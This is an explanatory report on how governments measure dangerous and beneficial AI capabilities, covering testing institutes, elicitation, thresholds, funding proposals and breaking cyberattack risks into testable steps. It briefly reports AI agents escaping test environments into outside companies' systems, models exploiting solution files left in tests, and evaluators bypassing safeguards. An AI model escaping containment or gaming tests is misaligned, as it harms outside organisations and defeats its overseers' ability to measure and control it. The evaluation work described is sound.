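# National capability evaluations: how governments can measure what AI models can do in areas of national concern

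## What a national capability evaluation is

A national capability evaluation is a programme in which a government measures, or pays others to measure, what artificial intelligence (AI) models can do in areas of national concern. Some of these areas are dangerous, especially cyberattacks and biological weapons. In others, such as medical research, the government hopes AI will help and wants to know where it already does. Most of the models are large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text. They can answer questions, write and run computer programs and, with suitable software, work through long tasks on their own. Developers release new models every few months, so a programme measures the same abilities in successive models and tracks how the results change.

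"Capability" here means only what a model can do when a competent person prompts and equips it. That can be much more than the model does for an ordinary user, who may prompt it badly or give up after one try, and more than its developer permits. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) similarly limits capability evaluations to what a system can and cannot do, leaving aside what happens once people use it.

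### The public bodies

In November 2023, the United Kingdom became the first country to set up a government organisation to test AI models. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation inside the government that tests leading models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten other countries.

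The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, according to NIST, the commerce secretary re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its official NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and reports from autumn 2026 use this newer abbreviation. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described the centre as "recently renamed" on 28 October. The change was probably caused by a presidential order of September 2026. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order directed federal agencies to write "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The centre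 makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks to national security. Most of its published work so far appeared under the name CAISI, so the older abbreviation is more convenient.

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, contributes secret knowledge of cyberattacks. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act. Nine countries and the EU belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members work out common testing methods. It was founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

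### From a priority to a decision

A test score means little to a minister until someone has connected it to a national priority and to a decision the government might make. The full chain runs from national priority to domain of concern, pathway, capability, test task, score and finally decision.

Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether AI models could help someone attack hospital networks. Its priority is to keep hospitals treating patients. Its domain of concern, the area in which it wants to know what models can do, is cyberattacks on hospitals. A pathway is a sequence of steps by which an actor could reach the harmful outcome (or, in other domains, a beneficial one). For example, an extortion gang might get in with a stolen password, move between machines until it reaches the patient records and backups, encrypt both, and demand payment.

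Each step requires certain abilities, and the ministry picks one it thinks matters, the ability to get from an ordinary office computer to the records server without human help. Engineers build an imitation hospital network with invented patients and no connection to the outside world. They give the model a login on a reception desk computer and tell it to fetch a particular file. Each model gets twenty attempts. Last year's best model succeeded once, and this year's best succeeds seven times. Before the test, the ministry had decided to pay for offline backups in every hospital if a model succeeded ten times. Seven is short of that, but because the number rose so quickly, the ministry may well bring the budget forward.

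The link between capability and pathway is usually the weakest in this chain. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says that without careful modelling of how harm would come about, evaluators "cannot translate evaluation results into actual assessments of risks". If gangs already move through hospital networks easily but find the first break-in hard, a model scoring seven out of twenty on the second step changes the risk little. The ministry also cannot take a low score on that step as reassurance about the others, because the institute found that performance varied greatly between areas of cyber work. Nobody can responsibly rehearse the real attack, so the test uses an imitation network. Someone therefore has to show that success on it correlates with success on a real one.

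The link between task and score is a second weak point. Carro and colleagues distinguish the criterion, the quality an evaluator cares about, from the metric, the mathematical function that puts a number on it, and warn that evaluators confuse the two. The ministry's criterion is skill at crossing a hospital network, and its metric is the share of attempts that end with the file. If an engineer carelessly left a copy of the file on the reception computer, a model could score well without that skill. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), lists solution files left in the testing environment among the shortcuts that models exploit.

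Published government evaluations often cover the middle of the chain. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in the domain of cyberattack. One capability they tested was exploit development, which means turning a known software flaw into a working attack. The task set was a test called ExploitBench, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) charts the success rates of Kimi K3 and other models with 95% confidence intervals. These rates are proper measurements, but governments need separate work to establish which attacks a higher rate would make easier, who the targets would be, and what to do about it.

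The decision an evaluation informs need not be about the model. It could be whether to have hospitals keep offline backups, which protect them whichever model the gang uses. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists informing policy among the uses of UK AISI's results, along with helping companies strengthen their safeguards and make deployment decisions.

The chain can be used equally well to evaluate benefits. A government worried about drug-resistant infections could list the steps from a proposed molecule to a tested medicine and measure how well models perform each one. If the models did well at proposing molecules but badly at planning the laboratory work, the government would have a reason to put research money into the laboratory work.

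### Benchmarks, elicitation, thresholds and access

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets an evaluator compare models; FedScoop calls it "essentially a standardized test for AI". Usage varies, and the International Network's guide uses "evaluation" for what others call a benchmark. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from CAISI, says that automated benchmarks cannot serve every purpose. It recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, a description that fits many ministries.

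Elicitation means bringing out a model's best performance. UK AISI's methods include rewording the instructions, adjusting the model's settings, training it further on the subject, bypassing its safeguards, and building software that gives it tools such as internet access or lets it try repeatedly. Poor elicitation makes a capable model look harmless. Scores come out too high if evaluators refine their instructions on the same tasks they later score, so UK AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate. The institute said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to come close to what a determined actor might extract. A score is therefore better read as a minimum estimate of what a model can do than as an upper limit.

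A threshold is a level of measured capability at which a government or developer has said it will act, such as the ministry's ten out of twenty. UK AISI aims to attach a set of evaluations to each threshold and to define in advance which results count as crossing it. The institute called this a longer-term ambition when it set out the aim. Defining the results in advance matters because once a result is in, anyone with a product to launch or a budget to defend has a reason to argue about what it means.

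Pre-deployment access is an evaluator's access to a model before its public release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, describes agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under which CAISI evaluates models before and after release. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Early access would give the health ministry some weeks to warn hospitals. It matters most for open-weight models, because their developers publish the trained model for anyone to download and cannot recall it afterwards. But access depends on the companies' consent. CAISI's agreements are voluntary, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that UK AISI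 has no legal power to make a company share a model.

### Neighbouring kinds of test

Safeguards are the measures that developers take to stop users from getting harmful help, such as training a model to refuse. An evaluator switches safeguards off or works around them to test capability, but leaves them on and tries to break through them to test the safeguards themselves. Confusing the two tests can lead an evaluator to underestimate a model. If the ministry's model refuses to work on the imitation network, it scores zero out of twenty, and the ministry may wrongly conclude that the model lacks the skill, even though anyone who gets past the refusal could still use it.

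The same questions can test both a model's capability and its safeguards, which makes the two easier to confuse. DualChem, a benchmark that Scale AI built in partnership with CAISI, consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop reports that Scale tested roughly 30 leading models on it to measure their capability. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. Scale also found that models which recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases, which is a finding about safeguards. The 67% score alone does not show how easily a novice could get the answers from the product on sale.

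Evaluators also use the term "propensity" for how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as deceiving its user. This differs from capability, which is whether the model is able to behave that way.

A government that wants to buy AI for its own offices has different concerns. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration, the US government's central purchasing agency, with its AI platform for federal staff. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes the focus as performance, security and functionality within users' real workflows. Here the evaluator wants to test the product as civil servants will use it, including its safeguards. A model that summarises patient letters very well could be well worth buying, whatever its score on the imitation network.

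Measures of effects on society record what has already happened, such as how many hospitals suffered attacks last year and in how many of those attacks the attackers used a model. Capability results come earlier, which is their main attraction for a government that wants warning, but a capability does no harm unless someone uses it. Uplift trials don't fit neatly into either category. In these trials, some people attempt a task with a model and others attempt it with only the resources they would otherwise have. Carro and colleagues exclude studies that treat a model's assistance as an intervention on human subjects, because they consider these to be measures of impact. UK AISI counts such trials among its techniques. A definition that includes uplift trials seems more useful for a government, since it ultimately wants to know how much more people can do with the model than without it.

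### Why developers' own results may not be enough

Developers also test their models, and they know them better than any outsider. But a company tests what its customers ask about and what might embarrass it, and has little reason to recreate the ageing network of one country's hospitals for a test. UK AISI lists freedom from conflicts of interest "in choosing which risks to evaluate for" as a benefit of outside testing. According to Scale, the government chose chemistry as the subject of DualChem. Carro and colleagues warn that without well-designed evaluations, governments may rely on incomplete or selectively reported information.

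Readers also need to know the method behind a result. Scores depend heavily on elicitation, so a reader who does not know the instructions, the tools and the number of attempts cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or inadequate testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a study of outside scrutiny of AI companies, found that third parties mostly take their own measurements and seldom verify a company's claims, partly because companies have not made claims specific enough to verify. Governments are not always more open. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing the hacking abilities of advanced US models. The White House then did not release the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Officials with access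 to the framework know how its tests work, but they lack that information for many company results.

Tests also become less reliable once they are widely distributed. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to such tests and that governments therefore need their own, made of material no model has seen. Scale has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells evaluations. The guide from the International Network, which does not sell them, also warns that models trained on a benchmark's contents may score too high, and suggests keeping questions or answers private.

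Lack of access to secret information is the hardest gap for a company to close. UK AISI notes that modelling a risk in detail often requires highly sensitive information about the paths to harm and the people who might take them. For example, an intelligence service may know which gang is targeting hospitals and which step of the attack it keeps failing at. A ministry could then build its test around that step, while a developer without clearance would have to guess which step to test.

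The developers' results still have value, and UK AISI presents its own work as a complement to them. It also thinks the science is too new for an independent evaluation to certify that a system is safe. Its evaluations instead provide a snapshot of what a given system can do and where it is vulnerable.

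## The proposals: what governments were advised to measure, and why

Governments were advised to monitor AI before they had institutions to do it. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark argued that AI kept surprising governments because they had no regular supply of facts about it. Finance ministries have inflation figures, but for AI, governments mostly convened experts when a question came up, which Whittlestone and Clark considered too haphazard and too slow. At the time, Whittlestone worked at a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, and Clark was a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

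### Watching the whole field

Whittlestone and Clark distinguish measurement from monitoring. Measurement means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, such as how well a system does a given task, and monitoring means repeating the measurement to detect changes. One measurement may be enough to tell whether a product meets a rule, but a government needs monitoring to notice trends it might want to correct. Whittlestone and Clark give the example of AI tools for attacking software improving faster than tools for defending it.

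They propose measuring two things: systems already in use, including their effects on people, and abilities that researchers are still developing. Their precedent for the first is a 2019 NIST study, which tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and found that performance differed significantly between demographic groups. They want audits like this to run continuously, because companies keep updating their products and because companies that expect an audit have a reason to fix problems beforehand. For abilities still in development, governments could count papers, follow scores on established benchmarks and track inputs such as computing power, which sometimes give earlier warning than the scores.

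Nobody can track all of this, so Whittlestone and Clark suggest that a government pick the domains it cares most about and assess how mature the relevant capabilities are in each. Britain's health service, for instance, could find out how good AI had become at medical diagnosis, see where its own data would help, and run competitions to improve the weak areas. In national security, analysts could read public research and code on subjects like recognising the same pedestrian on different cameras, or attacking software without human help. They don't provide a scale of maturity or a rule for choosing domains, so whoever runs the programme would have to work these out, which is the hardest part of the job.

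In their scheme, the government sets the aims and keeps the core data and tools, while universities or companies do some of the technical work. They don't estimate what this would cost, but the cheapest version gives more money to teams already doing similar work, and the most ambitious creates a new department. They would start with small pilots, each tied to an official who needs the answer. They worried about ending up with a measurement body that had no connection to the people making decisions. The suggested pilots include a competition to find weaknesses in widely used image recognition systems, a national log of harm from AI, and a tally of who controls the talent, data and computing power.

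They assumed that governments could learn what they needed from published research and from products that any customer could buy, and said they were not asking for privileged access to companies' internal work. But by 2026 companies were keeping much of their knowledge about leading models secret for competitive reasons, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. A government that relied on published research now would miss much of what it most wanted to know.

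### How the predictions turned out

Whittlestone and Clark ended with three predictions about what would happen if governments ignored their advice. We can judge these predictions only roughly, because some governments followed part of the advice and had testing institutes from 2023.

They predicted that companies would take advantage of the lack of measurement to release AI that harmed other people, and that governments would have no tools to respond. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then warned that its own models had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. These incidents harmed outsiders, but they lend the prediction little support because they were failures of containment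 during testing, rather than cases of a company releasing a harmful product because nobody was measuring it.

The prediction about surprise was more accurate. Whittlestone and Clark expected the information gap between companies and governments to widen, with nasty surprises for policymakers and then "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought a jump in AI's ability to carry out large cyberattacks autonomously. IFP reports that the White House then hastily set up a task force, and that the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. It also reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. IFP has a motive to stress the disarray because it wants a bigger budget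 for CAISI, but the events it reports are specific.

The lawmaking was hurried too, though it has produced far more bills than laws. In the same month as the Hugging Face breach, sponsors presented a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September a group of senators was negotiating a safety bill motivated mainly by an Anthropic researcher's resignation, according to LaCasse (*Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). The talks had stalled by the end of that month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican objection also blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

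IFP says that the government was unprepared "despite over a year of warning" that models were approaching this level. More measurement might have made the warning more precise, but officials did not act on the warning they had. Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 argument was meant to fix a lack of information, but this failure is closer to the one they feared for their own scheme, in which nobody connects the measurements to a decision.

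Their last prediction was that others would fill the gap, most likely companies paying for measurement that suited their commercial interests. This was about half right. IFP's *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs* (2025) describes AI evaluation as commercially driven, with companies favouring benchmarks that help them improve their products soon. But some of the best-known tests come from non-profits, such as the ARC Prize Foundation and the Center for AI Safety, which made Humanity's Last Exam with Scale AI. The non-profits have no model to sell, but they choose their own subjects, so a health ministry cannot expect them to answer its questions about hospitals.

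### Commissioning benchmarks for public goals

IFP proposes an office for Targeted Evaluations for Long-term Objectives in Science, or TELOS. It would pay for tests in areas that matter to the country but that companies and universities neglect. The office would fund grand challenges, which are long-term scientific goals often out of reach without a large advance, and evaluations, which are precise benchmarks that track progress towards those goals.

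TELOS would commission benchmarks from outside teams. In the first three months of a 12-month pilot, a working group from several agencies would hold workshops with scientists and pick five problems. About ten programme managers would then invite bids, consider unsolicited proposals and support promising existing benchmarks. The winning teams would build and run the tests, and the office would endorse them and host a public leaderboard. IFP suggests starting inside an existing agency such as NIST. Its candidate subjects include clinical trials, new materials, automated cyber defence and research into how AI models work internally.

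The office would choose among them by looking for three traits that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, associates with problems suited to AI: a vast number of possible solutions, a clear measure of success, and plenty of data or a reliable simulator. These criteria are sensible if the aim is quick progress, but they favour problems that are easy to score, and a ministry's most pressing problem may be hard to score.

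The pilot would cost $50 million. Each of the five evaluations would get $5 million, and the other $25 million would pay for staff, workshops and outside experts, so the full cost is $10 million per benchmark. IFP supports the $5 million figure with two earlier projects. Humanity's Last Exam had about a thousand contributors and cost far more than its $500,000 prize fund. TheAgentCompany, a test of office work, took 3,000 hours of labour, which IFP values at nearly $1 million. That comes to more than $300 an hour, which seems high even for good engineers. Still, a benchmark that needs new laboratory data or years of patient records could easily cost more than either project.

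The case for TELOS depends on benchmarks causing progress. IFP claims that whenever an evaluation becomes well used, the ability it measures improves. Its best example is the Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction, a competition that gave researchers a trusted way to compare methods for predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which most of the field regards as having solved the problem, depended on this competition. Another example is FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. When it launched in 2024, no model scored above 2%, and a few months later the best score was 25%.

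FrontierMath is weaker evidence than it looks, because models were improving at nearly everything in those months and their scores would probably have risen even if nobody had published the test. People also remember the benchmarks that were followed by fast progress. Whittlestone and Clark mention one that wasn't, Amazon's annual competition for robots that pick items and stow them on shelves, which ran from 2015 to 2017. They understood that Amazon ended it because progress had been slower than the company hoped. A good benchmark probably does speed up progress in a field that is ready for it, as protein folding was, but TELOS would have to find five such fields in three months.

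### Getting word to the defenders

A June 2024 plan for the coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities was meant for situations such as someone discovering that an unreleased model can break into power stations, where a public leaderboard is little help. Dual-use capabilities pose a serious risk to security or public safety and may also be useful for defence. The standard example is skill at finding software flaws, since an attacker can use a flaw to get in and the owner can patch it.

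The plan borrows from cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a flaw usally tells the software's maker before making it public. Anyone who finds a worrying capability, whether at the developer, in a government or working independently, would report it to a coordinator, preferably one inside the US government. The coordinator would judge how serious it is and pass it to whoever can do something about it, which might be CISA for a cyber capability and might include companies that make DNA to order for a biological one. The plan aims to give defenders as much time as possible before attackers learn of the capability or get hold of a model that has it.

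The plan leaves measurement to others and assumes that evaluation methods exist and will improve, although several of the 66 experts interviewed for it doubted that existing tests captured the risks they worried about. Its contribution is to explain why a finding might never reach the government. Companies fear that officials will leak their secrets. A tester who gets a model to infer classified nuclear information may commit a crime by receiving it. Proving that a model can design an illegal drug might require someone to make the drug.

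In the plan's worked example, a company finds partway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, who tells CISA, which confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council. Federal agencies then use the model to find flaws and get them patched. A year later, a hostile state has a similar model and achieves almost nothing with it. Something like the first half of this happened with Mythos in 2026, but CISA, the first agency to be told in the example, was the one still waiting for access to the model.

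The disclosure plan allows both voluntary and compulsory reports. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill for a fully compulsory scheme, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy within 90 days of becoming law. Developers of any system that took more than 10^26 operations to train would have to take part and, if the department asked, hand over code, training data and the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. A company that refused could not release the system and would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation.

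The programme would use classified tests, with testers as skilled as real attackers, to estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The incidents listed in the bill range from weapons in the hands of foreign adversaries to damage to civil liberties and labour markets. They also include loss of control, which the bill defines broadly enough to cover a model behaving "contrary to its instruction". Read literally, that includes minor errors, such as a chatbot writing four paragraphs when its operator asked for three. Evaluators would need a much narrower definition before they could test for loss of control.

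The computing threshold is easy to apply, but it is only a rough proxy for capability. Developers keep learning to get the same performance from less computing, so a dangerous model could fall below it. The department could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to pass a joint resolution approving it.

The tests have no pass mark, so a developer that takes part and hands over what the department requests may release its system whatever the results. The department sends the results to the developer in a formal report, and to Congress in a yearly recommendation on how to oversee advanced AI. It must also develop options that include nationalisation, in case superintelligence seems likely. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the bill, says the fines make the programme regulation in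 effect, and predicts that it would become active regulation. That seems plausible, since the programme's duties include producing options for regulation. The post also notes that the bill provides no new money.

Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, listed no action on the bill after it was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the sponsors were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". By then, the Speaker of the House had signalled that the House would not act on AI before its pre-election recess.

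### Staff and money

A government that can compel access to a model still needs people who can test it, and they are expensive. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, reports that AI companies frequently pay new PhDs twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers five times the cap or more.

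FAS proposes avoiding this with a federally funded research and development centre, a laboratory that an outside organisation runs for a government agency, as Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. The new laboratory would work for the Department of Commerce, which also houses CAISI. It would develop measurements that predict how models perform on real tasks, look for security flaws in foreign and American models, and advise on export controls. It could pay more than the civil service, and FAS thinks the freedom to publish there would attract researchers tired of company secrecy.

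A small version, with dozens of staff, might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, FAS offers a comparison with the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million. Testing other people's models keeps costs down, because training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions. The drawback is that recent centres of this kind took about 18 months to set up, long enough for developers to release several new models.

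IFP's 2026 costing instead estimates what CAISI would need to spend to do the work the government has already given it. The tasks come from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and from the commerce secretary's announcement of the centre. IFP groups them into four workstreams, estimates the cost of staff for each, and adds the cost of support staff, computing and contracts. An "equipped" CAISI, able to do all of these tasks, would need $84 million a year.

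| Part of the budget | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards, working with industry | $10.2 million |
| Support staff, computing, contracts and overheads | about $32 million |

A "limited" CAISI would need $26 million. It could run basic tests on new American and foreign models for the gravest risks, but would have little capacity to work with intelligence agencies or industry. CAISI had about $15 million for the 2026 financial year, a third of it from a loan. The White House asked for $27 million for 2027, close to what the limited version would need. It prepared that request before Mythos and GPT-5.5 came out. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre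 in law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Some of IFP's assumptions look optimistic. It expects most test suites to run for many years before they need major updates, which seems inconsistent with its own FrontierMath example. Its formula also leaves less than $6 million a year for computing, which could be too little for a centre that has to test every important model repeatedly and experiment to find each one's best performance. Its comparison with British spending, however, overstates what the US would need, because testing a model costs about the same in either country, whatever the size of the government's budget. IFP calculates that the US would spend $850 million if it gave AI evaluation the same share of its budget as the UK does.

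### Warning and steering

Whittlestone and Clark treated warning of danger and guiding research as two uses of the same measurements, but the later proposals make that harder to believe. IFP supports TELOS with a remark by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that "what we measure is what we get more of". This is a reason to publish a benchmark for drug discovery, but also a reason not to publish a test of how well models can plan the release of a pathogen.

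Even on a harmless subject, steering research and warning about capabilities call for different tests. A benchmark steers research by getting developers to train for it, but that training makes its scores unreliable for anyone who needs a warning about what a model can do. A single public leaderboard will therefore serve one purpose better than the other.

The usual reply is to keep hazardous tests secret, as the Senate bill would with its classified evaluations. Developers then cannot train for the tests, and outsiders get no list of dangerous skills to work on. But outside scientists cannot find the mistakes in a secret test, so ministers have to take its scores on trust, as does any company whose product a score might delay. A government could publish the scores and hide the tasks, but attackers could still learn from a high score that a capability exists and which model to go after. The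 disclosure plan would withhold that information too until defenders had had time to act.

Another reply is that developers would put little effort into scoring well on a weapons benchmark anyway, because nobody sells a model on its skill with pathogens. This is fairly persuasive for biological weapons but much less so for cyberattack. Companies pay people to break into their systems and report the flaws, so a model that is good at this has customers. A developer could read the charts that UK AISI and CAISI published for Kimi K3 and other models as a league table.

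In cyber work, though, more effort can also help. If defenders get the better model first, as in the disclosure plan's example, they can patch the flaws before anyone exploits them. A vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than a software patch, so the case for secrecy is stronger for biological tests than for cyber ones, and a government could reasonably set different rules for each.

A government can also use published results to encourage traits it wants in AI systems. Whittlestone and Clark suggest public rankings of deployed systems on traits such as fairness, so that companies compete to look good. The same approach could work for safeguards. A government could publish how well each model resists attempts to misuse it, but keep private the test of what the model could do without safeguards. TELOS, whose list of subjects already includes research into how models work, could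 commission such a ranking.

The proposals do not settle who should run the two kinds of test. IFP would start TELOS in an agency such as NIST, which already houses CAISI. The Senate bill would put the warning tests in the Department of Energy, which also runs the Genesis Mission. The department's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) page describes the mission as a programme that combines supercomputers, scientific data and AI to speed up research. Running both kinds of test in one agency has advantages, because a biologist who can write a good drug discovery test can often write a good weapons test too. But a department with a flagship AI programme to defend may be slow to publicise bad news about AI. The conflict would be greater for FAS's laboratory, which would look for security flaws in American models while supporting the department that promotes their export.

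## Breaking a domain of concern into abilities that can be tested

Before an agency can test a model in a domain such as cyberattack or drug discovery, someone has to turn the domain into tasks that a model can attempt and an evaluator can score. This is called decomposition, and it involves breaking the domain into pathways, the pathways into steps, and the steps into abilities. Decomposition determines most of what evaluators will be able to notice, and it requires a good deal of guesswork.

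### The method, worked through

The evaluator begins by choosing an actor and an outcome, since a model that greatly helps one attacker may be useless to another. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, includes a sample write-up of these choices. The actors are a small group with about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, who want to make one of the most tightly regulated pathogens. The assumption is that specialised laboratory technique stops many such groups, so the worrying ability would be giving expert advice on technique that a novice could follow. In the matching test, the model has to troubleshoot virology experiments. Readers can disagree with any step in this reasoning. For example, someone who thinks that such groups mostly fail to get hold of the pathogen would want a different test.

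Once the actor and outcome are settled, the evaluator writes out the pathways the actor could take to the outcome and finds the steps that now stop people. For each of these steps, the evaluator states the ability that would overcome it and writes tasks that require this ability. Finally, the evaluator sets the score that would change a decision.

For example, suppose the health ministry worried about extortion gangs has its advisers study past attacks and estimate how often a typical gang completes each step after completing the earlier ones. The numbers in this example are all invented.

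| Step | Gang's success rate |
|---|---|
| Get into an office computer with a stolen password | 0.9 |
| Work out how the network is laid out | 0.8 |
| Reach the records server unnoticed | 0.5 |
| Find and destroy the backups | 0.7 |
| Encrypt the records before staff intervene | 0.6 |

The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the five rates, 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 15%. If a model raised the weakest step from 0.5 to 0.9, that chance would rise to about 27%. A human expert who joined the gang and never failed at that step would raise it to about 30%. The model would therefore provide most of the increase that the expert could. This is alarming if such experts are rare, but much less so if gangs can already hire them cheaply.

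Raising a step's chance of success from *p* to *q* multiplies the overall chance by *q*/*p*, so the weakest step leaves the most room for improvement. The first step already works nine times in ten, so perfecting it would only raise the total from 15% to 17%. The ministry therefore tests models on crossing the network and spends little on testing whether they can log in with a stolen password.

The same arithmetic can justify the ministry's threshold of ten successes in twenty attempts for buying offline backups. At that rate the model does the step as well as the gang, and above it the gang would gain by handing the step over. This year's best model, with seven successes, is still worse than the gang. The ministry might delay a more expensive measure, such as having staff watch every hospital network around the clock, until the overall chance reached 25%. The other four rates multiply to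 0.30, so the model would need a success rate of about 0.83 (0.25 divided by 0.30), or seventeen successes in twenty attempts. Twenty attempts is a small sample for such a decision, because a score of ten is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

### Where the multiplication misleads

The calculation is useful for choosing which step to test, but it makes a poor forecast, partly because success at one step usually goes with success at others. A hospital that leaves old passwords active probably guards its server badly too. If the ministry's advisers measured each step separately across a mixture of hospitals, the same five averages could fit very different overall success rates. If all the failures fell on the same well-run hospitals, the gang would succeed half the time, the rate of its weakest step. If the failures were spread as widely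 as possible, it would never succeed, because the five failure rates add up to 150%, enough to put at least one obstacle in every hospital. To find where the actual rate falls between zero and 50%, someone has to run the whole attack on a simulated network.

Attackers can also retry a single step or the whole attack. Three independent attempts at the weakest step would raise its success rate from 50% to 87.5%, and the overall chance to 26%, almost as much as the better model did. A gang that makes ten independent attempts at the whole attack, each with a 15% chance, has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once. Retrying matters more with models than with people because running a model again is cheap. But the attempts are rarely independent. A model that lacks some piece of knowledge will probably fail for the same reason each time, and a hospital that notices the first attempt may lock the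 gang out.

The ministry should not treat 15% as an upper limit, because models may also find routes that nobody wrote down. Suppose that when the gang fails to cross the network, the model finds a way around the obstacle 40% of the time. The weakest step then succeeds 70% of the time and the total rises to 21%, although the model may have done badly on the ministry's test of the usual route. The model might also make the step unnecessary, for example by persuading a clerk to send the records.

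### Cyberattack: learning from real incidents

Cybersecurity offers the best evidence for breaking a domain into testable abilities, because attacks happen every day and defenders write them up. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind started from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin's standard list of seven attack stages, which runs from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. They then studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack, such as phishing, malware and attacks through flaws that nobody has yet reported, favoring those that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI.

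To find the bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues used detailed timelines of real break-ins and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage in past cases. They looked at cost because a model can make a step much cheaper without making it succeed much more often. A gang might already succeed at a step nine times in ten but need a month of a specialist's time for each attempt. A model that cut the month to an hour would barely change the success rate, but the gang could attack many more hospitals. Rodriguez and colleagues compare their approach to measuring inflation, because the evaluator keeps a "basket" of typical attacks and tracks how far each new model lowers its price.

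The researchers tried the method on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 challenges. That result is far too old to show what models can do now, but the breakdown by type of task is still useful. The model solved 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection and attribution, and about 6% of those on exploiting software flaws. Most existing tests concentrated on exploiting flaws, so an evaluator who relied on them would have missed what the model did best.

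The reported numbers are mostly success rates on challenges, so the price index is still more a plan than a measurement. The 12,000 cases also show what attackers tried to do with the models they had, which was often to get routine help with research and scripts. A basket built from those cases will be late to include attacks that only a much better model makes possible, unless someone revises it often.

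### Biological weapons: asking the experts

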